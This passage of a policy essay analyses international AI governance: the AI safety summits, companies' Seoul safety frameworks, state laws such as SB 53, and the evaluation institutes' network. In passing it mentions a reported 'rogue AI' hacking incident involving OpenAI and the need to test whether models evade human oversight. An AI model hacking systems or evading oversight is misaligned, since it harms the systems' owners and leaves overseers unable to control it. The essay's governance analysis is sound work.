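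The last reason is that governments change their priorities and reopen old compromises each time they notice a new effect of AI. The EU's AI Act began as technical market regulation. Once AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the specialists, and the law almost failed. The Paris summit, fifteen months after Bletchley, looks like another example. But the AI Act did pass, so a change of priorities does not necessarily undo earlier work.

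Leicht therefore wants researchers to prepare for sudden, narrow deals, which might follow a cyberattack, the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, or an arms race that the frontrunners can no longer sustain. That would mean making sure that likely mediators, such as Switzerland and Qatar, understand AI, and drafting modular proposals that tired leaders could adopt at a late-night crisis meeting.

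He relies on two historical analogies. One is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the great naval powers limited their fleets. He says good arguments had not stopped the naval race, and the treaty became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need of more ships. This supports his view of incentives, but no naval disaster forced the agreement. The powers acted because of cost, before another war. The treaty was also easier to verify than an AI agreement would be, because rivals can count battleships without seeing anything as sensitive as the inside of a competitor's model, and a crisis would not make that access less sensitive.

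The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is closer to what Leicht has in mind. It dealt with one risk from one country and won the support of China and Russia, and Iran mostly complied. Leicht points out that it did not last. A bigger problem for his argument is that this reactive deal worked, while it lasted, because states had already built an institution that could monitor it. The International Atomic Energy Agency was by then almost sixty years old. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and grew from there.

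Jordan Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) makes a similar point using a failed negotiation. Talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol after a decade of work. Ryan takes this as a reason to start designing inspections early. Leicht could fairly answer that an early start did not save that protocol. Leicht's argument is strong against expecting binding promises from summits, but much weaker against the institutes, whose tests and shared definitions a crisis negotiator would want to have ready.

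### Who writes the rules

UN-centred critics object more to the summits' membership than to their chances of success. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) cite a UN count of participation in seven major AI governance initiatives, which found that only seven countries took part in all of them and 118 of the UN's 193 members took part in none. They complain of exclusive standards and rules made by "small cliques". They argue that when a few advanced countries set the standards and evaluation methods, latecomers pay more to comply with rules they did not help write.

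They want a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly and powers to coordinate, set standards and oversee how states apply them. International conventions could gradually make the obligations binding. Experts would discuss routine risks, and senior government representatives would deal with the most serious ones.

The China-based World Internet Conference issued the paper, most of the paper's writing group came from Chinese institutions, and its criticism of export controls matches Beijing's interests, but none of this makes the count wrong. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-led the programme but is not listed among the writers, so the paper doesn't show that he had given up his narrow channels for the UN. The paper places the summits among the meetings that have "fostered global consensus" and doesn't call them a clique. That charge fits the Network better, which has ten members, not including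 China.

Ryan criticises a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation and share advanced chips. Ryan argues that the coalition could not verify what happened in rival countries, where some of the risk lies, and would lack legitimacy because it would expect compliance from states that had no say. Poorer countries with weak health systems and poorly defended infrastructure may be among the worst hit by an AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack, yet they appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits. Ryan would give the most exposed states a central role in setting standards for testing and reporting.

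This is a strong objection to a club of allies but a weaker one to Bletchley, where China, India, Kenya and Nigeria all signed the declaration. Supporters of the summits can also cite Dennis and colleagues, who think the UN is good at dialogue and norms but poorly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers. Wider membership doesn't guarantee that powerful states will agree, either. The Paris statement was the most inclusive of the series, but the United States didn't sign it.

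The two-track design only partly answers this objection. It would give excluded states a say on access and the public interest but leave advanced AI, the subject they want a voice on, to the core group. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a leading AI state and another country could co-host each summit, which would at least let an outsider help set the agenda.

### Voluntary norms and the race

Treaty advocates doubt that companies and states will keep voluntary promises when doing so harms their interests. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review proposals made since 2023 and warn that competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. Under the Seoul commitments, for example, a company that stops developing a dangerous model bears all the losses from doing so, and nothing in the text stops a rival from continuing.

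Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a threshold based on the computing power used to train a model. Above it, developers would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable, a legal power that the present institutes lack.

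Their review shows that the treaty proposals set computing thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a training run), a ten-thousandfold range. Testing is immature too. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe, which would make an order to pause development easy to dispute. A treaty would remove the problem of voluntary compliance but would still need the measurement science that the Network was founded to advance.

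Writing before Paris, Belfield proposed a way to connect the two approaches. He described a path to an international AI agency in five phases: the institutes test new models, they develop the Network, governments agree on safeguards at the summits, someone begins to monitor compliance, and inspectors try out audits of data centres. A separate agreement would let only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips. The voluntary norms would not have to restrain a race by themselves, because countries would need to meet the standards based on them to get the chips.

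This only partly answers the objection. The third phase needs summits that work on safeguards, and the Paris summit did not. The chip agreement would build on American export controls, which Zeng and colleagues regard as a cause of the division between countries. Belfield's nuclear precedent also gives limited support, because the International Atomic Energy Agency expanded by small steps but began with a binding statute that states approved in 1956. Its history shows that a treaty body can start small, but it does not show that informal summits can grow into one.

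## What the record shows on the disputed points

By late 2026, four summits had taken place and the Seoul commitments were two and a half years old. That is long enough to check some of the arguments about the summit model against what companies and governments did.

### The companies' promise

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. Ten months after that deadline, twelve of the twenty had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had proposed policies of this kind in 2023. A companion list, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names the other eight: Mistral AI, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, IBM, Samsung, and the only three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM had summarised its existing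 governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counted neither among the twelve.

The timing partly supports the idea that summits work as deadlines. More than half of the frameworks appeared in 2025, according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But Anthropic had published the first one in September 2023, before the first summit, and other companies had followed. The Seoul summit seems to have spread a practice that a few leading developers had already started.

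By METR's count, only nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, and only eight give conditions for halting development. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. The criteria are strict for a young industry and come from earlier work led by one of the study's authors, so the pattern deserves more weight than the absolute numbers. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which was central to the Seoul promise. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to keep their discretion over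 major steps such as pausing development.

The thresholds differ widely on cyberattacks, for example. OpenAI's "High" level applies once a model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. Google DeepMind's applies once a model gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google's, because OpenAI describes what the model can do and Google describes the damage that would follow. Anthropic had left its cyber threshold undecided, and it dropped the category in February 2026. Companies often rely on private tests, so outsiders have trouble telling whether a model has crossed any of these thresholds.

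*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's February revision also removed its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The company cited collective action problems. Treaty advocates had predicted something close to this. It is one case, and a change in a written policy doesn't settle what the company would do in an emergency. Still, Anthropic had the highest-scoring framework of the twelve, and the commitment it gave up resembled the strongest undertaking in the Seoul text.

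### The White House comparison

The evidence is better for an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House from 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company tests its models with outside red teams or limits access to model weights. They then looked for public evidence on each of 16 companies up to the end of 2024.

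The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, came last with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (Some of those eleven mostly don't develop models, so the promise fitted them badly in the first place.)

These scores could be too high or too low. Wang and colleagues counted a lack of disclosure as failure, although only one of the eight commitments required public reporting and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. But companies also got full credit for things they would have done anyway. The study measures how much public evidence there is that companies kept their promises, not whether the promises changed their behaviour. Its 53 percent is also not comparable with the 18 percent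 for safety frameworks, because Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written frameworks against a much stricter standard.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uncertainty to a flaw in the commitments' design, which included no mechanism for monitoring them or telling the public how companies were carrying them out. The Seoul commitments have much the same weakness, and outside groups such as METR have only partly made up for it.

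### The governments' thresholds

In January 2026, the risk thresholds that ministers had discussed at Seoul still had no authoritative and generally accepted version, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) described the existing thresholds as largely qualitative. A phrase like "meaningful uplift", for the help a model gives to someone building a biological weapon, identifies the right concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

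Politics explains part of this failure, but the technical problem is also hard. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive common minimum thresholds from expected harm. For each type of attack they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They do the calculation with and without AI and add up the differences across all types of attack. Then they apply a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model open to the public through an online interface and lower for a restricted one. It can be higher than 1 for a model with downloadable weights, because users can copy the model and strip out its safeguards.

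For cyberattacks, this gives a shaky number. The baseline is about $500 billion in global damage a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the attack volumes, success probabilities and release factors behind it are illustrative assumptions. The same paper gives no number for biological weapons because the evidence was too thin to support one. So in 2024 ministers would probably have struggled to agree on a defensible figure for these weapons even with the political will. They could have agreed on a qualitative threshold, as individual companies did, but they did not do that either.

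### From promise to legal duty

Voluntary norms had more success in becoming law. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act it supports is binding. Developers of models that pose systemic risk can follow the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and those that don't sign must show equivalent compliance another way. Signatories must write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Seoul commitments called for thresholds but did not require them to be measurable.

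California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess their thresholds. A company that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical text and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

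Publishing a framework was voluntary in 2024 but is now compulsory for large developers in California and hard to avoid in Europe. This is the best evidence so far that governments can later write voluntary norms into law. Zhang and colleagues credit the companies' frameworks with informing these laws, but that does not necessarily credit the summits, since some of the frameworks predate the Seoul summit.

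The American laws mostly leave the level of acceptable risk to the companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition determines which dangers a company's framework must cover, but not how likely such an event may be before the company has to stop. As of November 2026, California had no substantive standard that a model must meet before release, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses 2026), and its newer laws on AI auditors do not require any developer to have an audit. Because a company is penalized for breaking its own framework, a cautious legal department might prefer a vaguer one.

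California's SB 53 did badly in its first serious test. Pho (2026) reported in September, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that the act did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the law, said it was a mistake to settle for a narrower act than the bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Later that month, the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification and kill switches. A federal Department of Justice task force is targeting California's AI laws, so the effort to turn voluntary norms into binding law can still be challenged in the country that matters most to that effort.

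### Technical cooperation under new names

The British and American institutes and the Network all soon dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note in a post on its website. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In December 2025 the Network took its present name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

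In July 2026 the Network still had the same ten members as at its founding, including the United States, whose attitude had been the great uncertainty two years earlier. CAISI hosted the December meeting in San Diego. The United States has stayed partly out of self-interest, and CAISI (2026) promised to keep advocating for American interests in the Network as well as for high-quality measurement. The Americans have had some success, since the Network's first guidance document builds on a draft by the US standards agency NIST. Helping to write the methods gives the United States more reason to stay than goodwill alone would.

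The members have also done practical work together. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise led by Britain, Singapore and Japan and published in July 2025. The members tested AI agents (systems that plan, use tools and carry out tasks) for problems such as fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. In San Diego they agreed on some core principles of evaluation. They also agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems as well as the models inside them, but they did not agree on how to do it.

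In July 2026 the Network's members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). It guides outside evaluators through choosing a benchmark, designing a test, running it and finding errors. Much of the advice is about measuring fairly. A model may fail a task because the evaluator phrased the question badly, so evaluators who want to know the upper limit of its abilities may have to adjust their prompts, and should record every change. They should also check whether the model saw the answers in training, and compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample.

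This is useful, but it is a long way from the Network that Adan and colleagues had hoped for in 2024. The guidance doesn't cover the interpretation of results, red-teaming, tests of agents, or studies of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way or whether it helps people do something they otherwise couldn't. Governments would need most of these to assess the two capabilities that worried ministers at Seoul. Finding out whether a model helps an amateur make a weapon requires comparing people working with and without it, and finding out whether a model will evade human oversight requires studying how it behaves as well as what it knows. The members intend to deal with agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

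The guidance contains no agreed limit on any model, and the Network cannot block a release. The Network's stated purpose has also shifted from advancing the science of safety towards helping businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. Technical cooperation survived the change in political mood partly because the institutes kept to questions of method and described their work in terms the new governments could accept. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the technical work to survive without the summits in roughly this way, although he had wanted it to concentrate on the most severe risks.

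The International AI Safety Report has continued with fewer changes. An interim version came out for Seoul and the first full edition for Paris, followed by updates in 2025 and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which its chair, Yoshua Bengio, presented in New Delhi. The report still covers dangerous capabilities, thresholds and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability.

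### New Delhi and the choice of subject

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. About 300,000 people came, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), compared with about 150 at Bletchley. S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, described the open admission as a deliberate effort to democratise the event. Brookings found it more of a trade show than a policy conference.

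The main topics were the use of AI in public services and industry, its effect on jobs, and "AI sovereignty", the wish of many countries to control more of the technology they depend on. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) puts investment pledges at about $250 billion and welcomes the emphasis on health, farming and education as a corrective to a narrow focus on existential risk. The declaration is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. It calls secure and trustworthy AI "foundational", but presents it as a condition for public trust and economic gains.

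The New Delhi summit still included work on safety. Civil society groups held sessions on testing, and an OECD panel discussed a second version of the reporting system for the G7's code of conduct. As in Paris, though, this work depended on institutions and groups that had their own reasons to do it, and the host's declaration added no new tasks.

The summits focused on advanced AI while Britain was a host, and the focus changed as soon as it was not. Two later summits are a small sample, but they are the only evidence of what happens when hosting really rotates, and they bear out the fear that Velasco and colleagues expressed before Paris. This change doesn't show that the broader summits failed by their own standards. New Delhi was the first summit in the series hosted by a Global South country, and it gave developing countries more prominence than Bletchley had.

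Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. DFRLab wants it to move from setting out visions to shaping institutions and clarifying shared principles. Even if the Swiss return to advanced AI, the lengthening intervals between summits weaken the deadline argument. The gap has grown from six months to nine, then to twelve, and will be sixteen before Geneva. Velasco and colleagues proposed annual meetings with an interim meeting of a core group, but there is no such meeting in the present gap. Sixteen months is a long time in AI, so a company's promise could be out of date before it is checked at the next summit.

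### The United States and China

New Delhi succeeded where Seoul and Paris had failed in getting both the United States and China to endorse its declaration. The rest of the G7 and the EU also endorsed it. Brookings put the total in March 2026 at 91 countries and international organisations; another count gives 86 countries.

| Text | Main subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Severe risks and shared research | Yes | Yes |
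| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Risk thresholds, innovation and inclusivity | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Access, sustainability and cooperation | No | Yes |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Wide adoption and shared benefits | Yes | Yes |

At the same summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". His statement is consistent with the American signature because the declaration refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. Brookings takes the signature as a possible sign that Washington is open to informal cooperation while opposing binding rules and new institutions. The continued American role in the Network is stronger evidence of this than the signature, because it requires far more staff time than signing a declaration.

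The United States also had commercial aims. Kratsios told governments that "the gold standard in AI is made in America", and his delegation promoted a programme to export American chips, cloud services and models to countries that want their own AI capabilities. This partly vindicates the French and Indian organisers, who thought a wider agenda would draw in more governments. But a government that attends to win customers can achieve its aims without discussing risk thresholds.

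The table shows that China and the United States both signed the two texts that required least of them, which suggests that an informal process can get rivals to agree but not to accept constraints. China did not sign the text that came closest to setting limits, and the United States did not sign the Paris text, for reasons that apparently had little to do with limits. Four texts are too few to establish a rule, and Bletchley is an important counterexample to the view that rivals will agree only on pleasantries, since both countries recognised there that AI could cause catastrophic harm. However, neither text that both countries signed would oblige a government to change anything it was doing.

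China's policy has moved closer to the concerns of the early summits. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and official guidance names loss of control and weapons of mass destruction among the risks. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a domestic pledge in December 2024 to test models before release. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI have published a model framework with "red lines" that can trigger restrictions on development. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Chinese universities, want regulators to make such frameworks compulsory. If they succeed, China would have rules much like those of the EU and California without having agreed to them at any summit. Similar rules could reduce risk, but they would not by themselves show either government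 whether the other's companies were complying.

Two newer routes compete with the summits for governments' attention. The UN's Global Dialogue, first scheduled for July 2026, grew out of the Global Digital Compact that UN members agreed in 2024. It addresses the complaint about small cliques more directly than any summit, but the American rejection of global governance is a greater obstacle for a UN process than for a non-binding declaration. The White House also reached an accord directly with the companies in September 2026. Like the promises of 2023, the accord needed no other government's consent, which makes it quicker to conclude than a summit text but leaves out China and all other countries.
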